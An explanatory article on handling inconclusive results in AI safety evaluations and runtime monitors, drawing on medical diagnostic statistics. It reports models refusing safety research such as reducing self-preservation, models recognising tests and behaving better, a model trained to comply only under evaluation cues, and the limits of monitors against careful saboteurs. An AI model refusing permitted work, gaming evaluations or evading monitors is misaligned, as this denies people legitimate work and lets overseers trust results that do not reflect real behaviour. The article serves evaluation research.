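# Inconclusive Results in AI Safety Evaluation and Monitoring

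## Tests, monitors and the measures of their accuracy

An inconclusive result is a test result that supports neither the positive nor the negative answer well enough to act on. Such results occur in blood tests, fingerprint comparisons, and checks of AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Evaluators design most AI checks to give a yes or a no, because a company must then release a model or hold it back, or a program must run the next command or stop.

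### Evaluations, monitors and judge models

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI model's abilities or behaviour, often carried out before the model's release. The model being tested is called the target model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines evaluation more broadly in its glossary, to include assessments of a system's vulnerabilities and potential impacts, and assessments made after release.

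*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, describes a test of whether three OpenAI models could find and exploit a way into a simulated company network on their own. The network's designers had not planted any weaknesses. The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

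A score of twelve out of twelve is easy to interpret, but a failure would have been harder, since a model can fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools or too small a budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier cyber test by the same institute, in which a tenfold larger budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. A low score on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Yet developers often need a definite answer from such scores, because many of them have set risk thresholds, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as limits that trigger specific precautions once a model exceeds them.

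A runtime monitor checks an AI's inputs, outputs or actions while the AI is in use. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has one. Claude Code is an agent, meaning that it works through a task in many steps and runs commands on the user's computer. Originally it asked the user to approve commands and file changes, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic was concerned that people stop paying attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a language model does most of the approving. It reads the user's messages and the agent's next command, then gives a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow. If the answer is yes, it reviews the case again and reasons in writing before it decides. Every command that reaches the monitor is either blocked or allowed. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its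 plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

A judge model is a language model that rates another model's output or transcript. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice exam, but a long conversation has to be read, and human readers are slow and expensive. Petri, a set of free testing tools that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses a judge model. One model, the auditor, acts out scenarios with the target model, including some that give the target a chance to deceive. The judge then reads the transcripts and scores them for misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what people intended). The monitor in Claude Code also makes judgements, but it must do so before the command runs, whereas Petri's judge reads the transcript afterwards.

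A judge model can be wrong. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators compare the judge's ratings with human ratings on a representative sample. This comparison requires a measure of how often the judge is right, and medicine has long had such measures.

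### Measuring accuracy

To find out how often a test is right, researchers need another way to learn the true answers. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) calls this the reference standard, the usual medical term for the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. Many doctors used to say "gold standard", but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* avoids that term because it suggests an authority beyond dispute. In AI research, the reference standard is often a group of people who read transcripts. Sometimes the experimenters know the answer because they planted the danger themselves.

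Once researchers know the true answers, they sort the cases into a two-by-two table. The letters below follow *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*. The numbers come from a worked example in *Study design*, in which 40 of 200 people have a disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 32 (a) | 40 (b) | 72 |
| Tests negative | 8 (c) | 120 (d) | 128 |
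| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that test positive, a/(a + c). Here it is 32/40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that test negative, d/(b + d), which is 120/160, or 75%. The 8 sick people who test negative are false negatives, and the 40 healthy people who test positive are false positives.

Anthropic measured something close to sensitivity when it compared auto mode with human approval. Its research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Anthropic reported that the testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%) and that auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Because all the planted commands were dangerous, these figures don't measure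 specificity, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Specificity has to be measured on harmless cases, and raising it usually lowers sensitivity. Anthropic found that the quick first stage of auto mode, on its own, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With the second stage added, the monitor blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the unauthorised ones. Specificity rose from 91.5% to 99.6%, while sensitivity fell from about 93% to 83%. Fifty-two cases are few, and the commands differ from those in the study with paid testers, so 83% and 89% are each the monitor's sensitivity on one set of cases rather than its sensitivity in general.

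Someone who has just received a positive result usually wants to know how likely it is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, a/(a + b), calculated across a row of the table instead of down a column. In the example it is 32/72, or 44.4%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, d/(c + d), which in the example is 120/128, or 93.8%.

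Predictive values depend heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive. (Medical papers call it prevalence.) The base rate among the 200 people is 20%. Give the same test to 10,000 people of whom 100 are sick, a base rate of 1%, and it will find 80 of the sick. It will also flag a quarter of the 9,900 healthy people, which makes 2,475 false positives. Only 80 of the 2,555 positive results are then correct, or 3.1%, although the test has not changed. In general,

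positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that researchers generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test. The predictive values, however, change with the population.

Most of the traffic that AI monitors check is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can make most of their flags wrong. *SITO* (2026) is an outside check of a commercial filter for harmful text, with separate results for six categories of harm. In three categories, the filter wrongly flagged some harmless texts. If 1% of a platform's traffic were harmful, only 18 to 36% of the flags in those categories would be correct. In the other three, the filter flagged no harmless texts, but each category had only 115 to 118 harmless English texts, too few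 to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, again with 1% of traffic harmful, one flag in five would be correct.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to look for signs of suicide risk or self-harm in 20,000 conversations between real users and Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the judge's answers and found such signs in 6. The judge had flagged all 6 of these and 5 of the other 594, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%. Because such signs were rare, only 6 of its 11 flags were correct despite the high specificity. The sensitivity estimate also rests on just six conversations, and its 95% confidence interval reaches down to 54%. Five false alarms matter little when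 clinicians give each flag a second reading, and the researchers deliberately chose a cautious setting for the judge.

The likelihood ratio of a result is the rate at which it occurs in truly positive cases divided by the rate at which it occurs in truly negative ones. In the example of 200 people, the ratio is 80% divided by 25%, or 3.2, for a positive result and 20% divided by 75%, or about 0.27, for a negative one. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Before the test, the odds that one of the 200 people is sick are 40 to 160, or 1 to 4. After a positive result they are 3.2 to 4, the same as the 32 to 40 in the top row of the table. A result with a ratio far above 1 makes the condition much more likely, one with a ratio near 0 makes it much less likely, and one with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

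### When the monitor cannot decide

Each of these tables has two rows because the test gave only two answers or because someone reduced its results to two. The judge in the Ash study read each conversation four times, and its readings did not always agree. For the second batch of 10,000 conversations, Stamatis and colleagues counted a conversation as flagged only if at least three of the four readings found signs of risk. In the first batch, where a single flag had been enough, 318 conversations had drawn one or two flags and 258 had drawn three or four. The follow-up confirmed no case among the 318 in which a user at risk had gone without crisis resources, so the stricter rule was probably harmless there. But it still recorded a large group of conversations with split readings as negative.

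A monitor could instead label such cases separately as "cannot determine". The following example, used from here on, is invented and has round numbers. A monitor processes 10,000 agent sessions, each a complete record of an agent working on a task. According to the reference standard, 100 of the sessions are harmful, so the base rate is 1%. The monitor may flag a session as harmful, clear it as harmless, or label it "cannot determine".

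| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Cleared | 8 | 9,400 | 9,408 |
| Cannot decide | 12 | 480 | 492 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitor gives a definite result on 9,508 of the 10,000 sessions. This share, 95.1%, is its coverage, which medical papers call test yield. Most of these results are correct. Of the monitor's 100 flags, 80 are right, and only 8 of the 9,408 sessions it clears are harmful, fewer than one in a thousand.

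The monitor's sensitivity depends on how one counts the 12 harmful sessions that it could not decide, which the definition of sensitivity does not cover. Counting them as misses, because the monitor did not flag them, gives 80/100, or 80%. Leaving them out gives 80/88, or 91%. Counting them as flags, because the monitor did not pass them as harmless, gives 92/100, or 92%. All three calculations are correct, so a buyer comparing this monitor with a rival's could reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure each seller published. Specificity also depends on how one treats the 480 harmless sessions.

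The likelihood ratio handles inconclusive results better, because each possible result has its own ratio. A flag occurs in 80% of harmful sessions and about 0.2% of harmless ones, a ratio of 396. A clearance has a ratio of about 0.08. The "cannot decide" answer occurs in 12% of harmful sessions and 4.8% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 2.5. It raises the chance that a session is harmful from 1% to 12/492, or 2.4%. That is hardly enough to treat the session as an attack, though a clearance would have been far more reassuring.

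The 492 undecided sessions outnumber the flagged ones by almost five to one, and they contain more of the missed harm than the cleared sessions do. Should reports on the monitor list them separately, or count them as flagged or cleared? And what should the system's operators do with them?

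## The different kinds of inconclusive result

How operators should handle the 492 undecided sessions depends on why the monitor could not classify them. If the monitor crashed halfway through a session, running it on that session again may be enough. If it processed the whole session and the agent's behaviour was ambiguous, a second run will probably be no clearer. Medical researchers have sorted inconclusive results by type since at least the 1980s, and most of their categories also apply to AI.

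### The medical classifications

*Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (Simel, Feussner and colleagues, 1987) distinguishes three types of result that are neither positive nor negative. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet the minimum standard for adequacy. An intermediate result has a likelihood ratio between that of a negative result and that of a positive one. An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it leaves the probability of disease roughly unchanged. The last two definitions overlap, because 1 also lies between the ratios of a negative and a positive result. It is simplest to keep "intermediate" for results that shift the probability somewhat.

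Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, complained that published studies use the terms "uninterpretable", "intermediate" and "indeterminate" interchangeably. They first divided inconclusive results into invalid and valid ones. A result is invalid if it is missing or if the feature that the test looks for is unreadable. It is valid if the test worked but the answer is not clearly positive or negative. Uninterpretable results are therefore invalid, while intermediate and indeterminate results are valid. Simel and colleagues had put all three types in one "uncertain" row of the results table. Shinkins and colleagues used the table only for valid results and counted the invalid ones separately.

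A contaminated urine culture is an invalid result. The laboratory grows bacteria from the sample to find out whether the patient has an infection. If the sample reached the laboratory late, bacteria may have multiplied in it on the way, and the culture no longer shows what was in the patient's urine.

A blood test for brain natriuretic peptide (BNP), a marker of heart failure, can give valid inconclusive results. In patients with sudden breathlessness, a level below 167 nanograms per litre counts as no heart failure and a level above 462 counts as heart failure. A measurement of 300 may be accurate but is still inconclusive, because people with and without heart failure both have such levels. Unlike the contamination of a urine sample, the limits of this middle range are partly a choice, because they depend on how harmful each kind of error would be. If doctors became more worried about missing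 heart failure, they could lower the bottom limit, and some patients would move from "no heart failure" to "inconclusive" with no change in their blood.

Other tests sort results into categories instead of measuring a level. A Western blot for HIV shows antibodies in the patient's blood as bands, one for each viral protein they recognise. Some blots show one or more bands but not the combination that counts as positive. The test has worked, but the result is neither positive nor negative. Laboratories often call such a result "indeterminate", but a result with that name does not necessarily have a likelihood ratio near 1.

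### When repeating the test helps

Repeating a test can fix an invalid result if the cause was an accident. If chance contamination spoils one urine sample in 20, it will spoil two in a row only once in 400. Repeating the test doesn't help if the cause persists. For example, in some people the appendix lies behind the first part of the large bowel, where ultrasound may not show it, and a second scan may miss it for the same reason.

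Repeating the test usually doesn't change a valid inconclusive result. If a patient has a BNP level of 300, a second sample will also show about 300 unless the patient's condition has changed. Measuring the level more precisely doesn't help, because the levels of sick and healthy people overlap, but a different test might.

A judge model can give different answers when it reads the same transcript more than once. Repeated readings average out this randomness, but they don't resolve ambiguity in the transcript. If a judge flags an ambiguous transcript in about half of its readings, a hundred readings will only give a more precise estimate of that rate.

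### An undecided result as evidence

In the example of 10,000 sessions, "cannot decide" had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2.4%. It was therefore an intermediate result, and an operator who ignored it would be ignoring weak evidence of harm. It would have been indeterminate if only about 5 of the 492 sessions with that result had been harmful, the same 1% rate as among all sessions.

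An inconclusive result can also be reassuring. Shinkins and colleagues reprinted results from a study of CT scans for bladder cancer, in which the scan was inconclusive for 10 of the 148 patients with cancer and 101 of the 599 without it. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so an inconclusive scan lowered the chance of cancer from 20% to 9%, which is still far too high to send a patient home.

Even an invalid result may carry information. Heavy calcium deposits can make an ultrasound image of a heart valve unreadable, and one study that Shinkins and colleagues cite found that the valve's weight was related to whether doctors could interpret the image. An unreadable image is therefore a hint that the valve is calcified. A urine sample accidentally contaminated with skin bacteria provides no similar information about the patient.

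A single label for all undecided cases can hide these differences. Suppose the monitor crashed in 200 of the 492 sessions, 2 of them harmful, and the other 292 were ambiguous, 10 of them harmful. The crashes then occurred in 2% of both harmful and harmless sessions, so a crash has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. An ambiguous result has a ratio of about 3.5. The overall harm rate of 2.4% is too high for the crashed sessions, of which 1% are harmful, and too low for the ambiguous ones, of which 3.4% are harmful.

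### Broken runs and recognised tests

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, routinely deals with invalid results. It gives a model six independent runs at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators often have to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task itself needs fixing. They also check whether the model's token budget was large enough. A run that ended because a server went down is like the contaminated urine culture, and scoring it as a failure would count an infrastructure fault against the model.

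A result can also be inconclusive because the output is unusable. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) altered the internal activity of several language models while they generated text. At some settings one of the models, Qwen3-32B, returned empty responses, which the researchers left out of the average scores. Because the empty responses came with particular settings and not at random, they could reveal something about what those settings do. A judge model's reply can be unusable too, since it may be blank or contain no rating.

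A test may also be invalid even when all of its software works. If a target model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better for that reason, the transcript records how it behaves in tests, while the evaluators wanted to know how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes a certain test, and a badly behaved one passes 10% of the time if it does not recognise the test. A pass is then a tenth as likely from the badly behaved model as from the well-behaved one (a likelihood ratio of 0.1), which makes it good evidence against bad behaviour. If the badly behaved model recognises the test every time and always passes, the ratio is 1, however often the evaluators rerun the test. Reruns help only if the model sometimes fails to recognise it.

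*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, good behaviour in any finite set of such tests cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that complies only when those signs are present. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. It behaved differently when prompts conveyed the same purpose without those signs. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but it is not evidence that models already in use behave this way.

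In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute studied whether current models recognise tests. They placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. When the simulation, which was built on Petri, presented ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely tell the transcripts from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, often because the models identified the situation as sensitive and high-stakes in their reasoning. Without being asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned in writing first. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

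A run can still be valid if the model mentions that it might be in a test. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised this possibility, carried on with the task, and later reasoned as if the situation were real. Frequent mentions are a more serious problem, and they led Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to decline to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Scores out of range and too few trials

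A result can be inconclusive because the test works but is too easy for the model, as has happened with METR's main measure. METR rates each task by how long a human expert needs for it, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. To locate it, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were rated at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks and described the model as at the upper end of what it could measure.

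A score at the top of the range still rules out a very short time horizon, so whether it counts as inconclusive depends on the question. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An evaluator can conclude from this that the horizon exceeds 4 hours, but not whether it exceeds 24.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave two reasons for such a wide interval. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of measuring it. The statistical method also mattered more at the top of the range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered the estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%, while those for earlier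 AI models changed less.

METR needed longer tasks to solve this problem, rather than more runs of the same ones. It added some in November 2026, along with more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The difficulty remains. METR describes the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

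An inconclusive result is easier to remedy when it comes from too few trials. If a model succeeds in 3 of 6 runs of a task, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 12% to 88%. With 30 successes in 60 runs, it is about 37% to 63%. Repetition helps here, as it rarely does with a valid result, because the doubt comes from chance variation between runs. Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the width of the interval.

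### Unclear criteria

Sometimes evaluators have a complete transcript and enough runs, but the criterion doesn't settle how to score them. In Petri, the auditor model can roll a conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach, which produces several branches. Suppose the target mentions being tested in the first of two branches but not in the second. It is then unclear whether to count the target as having recognised the test. Souly and colleagues scored branched conversations in three ways, which here would give no for the last branch, yes for any branch, and 50% for the average over all branches.

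The definition of "sabotage" can also leave a result inconclusive. A judge model flagged a small share of the institute's transcripts as sabotage. Human reviewers read a subset of these and concluded that all were false alarms, mainly because the target had given reasonable grounds for doing the task imperfectly. The researchers thought misunderstanding was the most likely explanation but could not completely rule out sabotage. Two informed readers could disagree about such a transcript without either having misread it. Running the scenario again would not settle their disagreement, but a more precise definition might.

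### Results that only look inconclusive

A negative result has a likelihood ratio well below 1. In the example, the monitor's clearances had a ratio of about 0.08. A negative result is a definite answer, although it can be wrong.

Partial success is usually a definite result too. METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate of about half is a measure of how well it does on tasks of that length. This is a problem only if nobody decided in advance what rate counts as a pass.

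Low confidence describes the person or model giving the rating. A judge that is 60% sure a transcript is harmful leans towards yes, and whether that is enough to act on depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A rater can also be completely confident that a case is undecidable, for example because half of the transcript is missing.

When a target model answers "I don't know", the evaluator still has a clear result, because that answer is part of the behaviour under test. It counts as a missed question in a chemistry quiz, but it may be the right answer in a test of whether the model invents facts.

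### A refused run

Refusals are harder to classify. In the institute's sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the preview of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research at all. In some refusals, the stated reason was the research's aim, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. In others, it was that an AI should not help to train itself, or that such broad changes needed human approval. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and the researchers saw no similar refusals from GPT-5.

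A refusal shows that a model will not help with safety research, but it does not show whether the model is able to do the work. The institute was testing whether the model would secretly do the work badly. A model that openly refuses has not done so in that run, but nobody has seen how it would have done the work. For this question, a refused run is best treated as a missing result, and therefore as invalid. In most scenarios, the institute told the auditor to convince the target that the task was against its interests without making it refuse outright, which fits this reading.

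How evaluators classify refusals affects the sabotage rate they can rule out. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 runs and completes the other 60 without sabotage. The 60 clean runs are compatible with a true sabotage rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. Counting the refusals as clean runs would lower that limit to about 3% without any additional evidence. The refused runs are also unlikely to be a random sample. Souly and colleagues found that whether a model refused depended largely on the aim of the research, and sabotage seems most likely on the tasks a model objects to.

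In scenarios without a user, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often submitted the task without attempting it. They then received automatic messages to continue, and after two or three rounds they occasionally complied, which produced a usable run. Those runs are evidence of how the models work after repeated prompting, which may differ from how they work when they accept a task at once.

### "Not detected" when little was visible

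The value of a "no evidence found" result depends on how likely the search was to find the behaviour if it was present. The likelihood ratio of "not detected" is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Suppose 20% of models have a behaviour and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search detects 95% of real cases, finding nothing lowers the chance that a model has the behaviour from 20% to about 1%. If it detects 10% of real cases, the chance falls only to about 18%. Evaluators would write "not detected" in both cases, but the second result is close to indeterminate.

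Souly and colleagues got a result of this kind for GPT-5. They found no case in which it mentioned being tested, a lower rate than for any of the three Claude models. But they could not read GPT-5's reasoning, and it generally wrote less text than the others when using its tools. The result is sound evidence that GPT-5 did not mention tests in its visible output, but much weaker evidence that it did not recognise them. It is still some evidence, because recognition can show in visible text, as when Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in about a quarter of cases even with its written reasoning switched off.

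Even a complete transcript may contain little to detect, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt from a test and one from a real conversation, the best probe for each model could tell which was which more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when a judge model read the outputs from one set of test prompts, it found no sign in at least 93.9% of them that the model knew it was being tested. This contrast is weakened by the researchers' instruction that the judge choose the lower category when in doubt, which meant some unclear outputs were counted as showing no sign. The real and test prompts also came from different collections, so the probes may have picked up differences in style. Still, a model's not mentioning a test is weak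 evidence that it has not recognised one.

The same caution applies to the institute's main finding, that none of the four models sabotaged the research. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that a model might sabotage work only when it was highly confident of not being caught. Their tests had a fair chance of exposing a careless saboteur, so the finding is a negative result for that kind of model, but the likelihood ratio could be close to 1 for a careful one.

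## How dropping or reassigning inconclusive results distorts accuracy figures

Because the definitions of sensitivity and specificity do not cover inconclusive results, researchers must leave these results out or count them as positive or negative. In 1987, *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* reported that some researchers excluded patients with such results and others entered them in the wrong cells of the two-by-two table. Depending on the choice, the same scans can appear almost free of errors or appear to produce a hundred false positives.

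### One set of scans, four sets of figures

Shinkins and colleagues reprinted the results of CT scans for bladder cancer in 747 patients at a hospital clinic for people with blood in their urine. Of the 148 patients with cancer, 130 had a positive scan, 10 an inconclusive one and 8 a negative one. Of the 599 without cancer, 1 had a positive scan, 101 an inconclusive one and 497 a negative one. The table shows four ways of treating the 111 inconclusive scans.

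| Inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 130/138 = 94.2% | 497/498 = 99.8% | 130/131 = 99.2% |
| Counted as positive | 140/148 = 94.6% | 497/599 = 83.0% | 140/242 = 57.9% |
| Counted as negative | 130/148 = 87.8% | 598/599 = 99.8% | 130/131 = 99.2% |
| Counted as errors | 130/148 = 87.8% | 497/599 = 83.0% | 130/232 = 56.0% |

The method in the last row, intention to diagnose, counts an inconclusive scan as a false negative if the patient has cancer and as a false positive if the patient does not.

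With the inconclusive scans left out, the test correctly classified 627 of the remaining 636 patients (99%), but those 627 are only 84% of the patients who had a scan. Shinkins and colleagues call the 84% figure the test's "effectiveness". They recommend handling inconclusive results in the way that matches how doctors will use the test.

The hospital's researchers were considering the scan as a replacement for flexible cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the bladder with a thin camera. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a rigid cystoscopy, just like patients with a positive one, so Shinkins and colleagues counted inconclusive scans as positive. Under this plan, 242 patients would go on to rigid cystoscopy, including 102 without cancer.

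The chance of cancer is 99% for a patient whose scan was clearly positive, but 58% for a patient referred for cystoscopy after either a positive or an inconclusive scan. A hospital that saw only the 99% figure might plan for one unnecessary cystoscopy in a group like this and end up doing 102.

The same problem affects tests that sort results into grades. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study that graded MRI scans for torn knee cartilage on a five-point scale. The scans' specificity was 94% or 47%, depending on which grades the researchers counted as positive.

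### Why leaving results out can bias the figures

Leaving out inconclusive results amounts to assuming that they would have split the same way as the definite ones. The first row of the table leaves out 10 inconclusive scans from patients with cancer. Because 94.2% of the definite scans in that group were positive, this amounts to assuming that about 9 of the 10 would have been positive too. For patients without cancer, it amounts to assuming that nearly all 101 inconclusive scans would have been negative. These assumptions are generous, because the radiologists could not classify the scans.

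Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on why the results were inconclusive. Stahlmann and colleagues describe three patterns that Begg, Greenes and Iglewicz set out in 1986. Results may be uninterpretable at random, or the chance of an uninterpretable result may depend on whether the patient has the disease, or on both the disease and the result the test would otherwise have given.

The first section's example of 200 people, 40 of them sick, illustrates all three. The first row below shows what the results would be if the test worked on everyone. In the other rows, the test fails on some people, and the researchers leave those people out.

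| People left out | Sick: positive / negative | Healthy: positive / negative | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32 / 8 | 40 / 120 | 80% | 75% | 44% |
| A random quarter of each group | 24 / 6 | 30 / 90 | 80% | 75% | 44% |
| A random half of the healthy | 32 / 8 | 20 / 60 | 80% | 75% | 62% |
| A quarter of each group, mostly people the test would get wrong | 28 / 2 | 10 / 110 | 93% | 92% | 74% |

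Random failures, such as an accidentally contaminated urine culture, only shrink the sample. The hospital's researchers also had five scans that failed for technical reasons. They found that these failures were unrelated to cancer, so they left the scans out of the analysis but still reported how many had failed and why.

When a test's chance of failing depends only on whether the person has the disease, sensitivity and specificity stay correct, because sensitivity is calculated only from sick people and specificity only from healthy people. The positive predictive value is calculated from both groups, and it rises from 44% to 62%. If the laboratory later repeats the failed tests successfully, 20 more healthy people will test positive and the figure will fall back to 44%. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and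 Chu, 2014) gives a real example from Begg and colleagues, an X-ray examination of the bile ducts that can be uninterpretable more often in people without a blockage than in people with one.

In the last row, the test fails mainly on people it would have misclassified, such as those whose measurements lie close to the threshold. Leaving them out removes 6 of the 8 false negatives and 30 of the 40 false positives, so every figure improves. Leaving people out can also lower the figures. If the test would have detected all 10 of the sick people left out, the sensitivity would have been 22/30, or 73%, instead of 80%.

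Researchers cannot tell the second row from the last by counting failures, because in both the test fails on 10 sick people and 40 healthy ones. They have to find out why it failed, and Stahlmann and colleagues warn that no one can ever fully verify the answer from the data.

The bladder scan data rule out the first pattern, because the scan was inconclusive in 7% of patients with cancer and 17% of those without, a difference too large to be due to chance. The data don't show whether the inconclusive scans would have been harder to classify correctly than the rest, although that seems likely.

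### An easier sample

Patients with inconclusive results are often the hardest to diagnose. Stahlmann and colleagues explain that some may have a disease that has not fully developed. A study that drops these patients compares clearly sick people with clearly healthy ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes the remaining patients as "an unrepresentative spectrum of extremes". Medical researchers call the resulting error spectrum bias.

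Their review includes a possible example from the use of ultrasound to find blood clots in the leg. One study, in which emergency doctors did the scans, enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Other studies, which did not enrol patients in turn, reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% or more. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that these studies may have excluded complex cases or ambiguous results. The studies may also have differed in other ways, so exclusions may not explain the whole gap.

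*The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) analysed a blood test for carriers of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease, in 75 women who were carriers and 134 who were not. When every woman received a definite answer, one of sensitivity and specificity was 73% and the other 88%. Landsheer then tried several methods of setting aside women with mid-range values. The strictest set aside 53% of the women, and the two figures rose to 86% and 93% for the remaining women.

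The blood test had not improved. The strictest method removed 65% of the non-carriers but only 31% of the carriers, which raised the share of carriers in the sample from 36% to about half. A method that set aside only 20% of the women gave slightly lower accuracy but more correct diagnoses overall.

A study can legitimately exclude the middle range of values if doctors will also set those values aside and order another test for those patients. The higher accuracy figures then describe the patients who get an answer. Stahlmann and colleagues insist that a study make clear which range of values its figures apply to, since readers will otherwise greatly overestimate the test's accuracy.

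### Coronary scans

Much of the evidence on the size of the effect comes from CT scans used to look for narrowing in the coronary arteries, which supply the heart. Calcium in the artery walls can make parts of these scans unreadable. The reference standard is conventional angiography, in which a doctor threads a tube to the heart and injects dye.

*Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, Schütz's 2013 doctoral dissertation, presents a review that he and two colleagues published in 2012. Of 120 eligible studies with 10,287 patients, only 26, with 2,298 patients, reported enough detail to compare the methods. Pooled sensitivity was 98.2% under the usual two-by-two table and 92.7% under intention to diagnose, so the share of diseased patients counted as missed rose from 1.8% to 7.3%. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan fell from 9.1 to 4.4.

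A smaller study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, found a larger effect. It examined 285 arteries in candidates for a new heart valve, and 78 were unreadable. Including those 78 lowered the positive predictive value from 56% to 27% and the overall accuracy from 87% to 66%. The negative predictive value stayed at 95%, which suggests that the researchers counted unreadable arteries as positive. If so, the overall accuracy figures imply that only about 8 of the 78 were diseased.

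### Is intention to diagnose itself biased?

Ma and colleagues objected that intention to diagnose replaces one bias with another. They treated an unreadable scan as a missing value and tried to estimate how accurate the test would have been if every scan had been readable. They compared methods on simulated reviews of 30 studies each, in which the test had a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%. When 10% of the results were missing at random, leaving them out gave nearly correct estimates, while intention to diagnose underestimated sensitivity by 12.6% of its true value and specificity by 11.9%.

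The reason is simple arithmetic. A test that gives no answer for a tenth of sick people can't score above 90%, however good its answers are. In general,

sensitivity under intention to diagnose = sensitivity among definite results × coverage among people with the disease.

For the bladder scans, this is 94.2% × 93.2%, or 87.8%.

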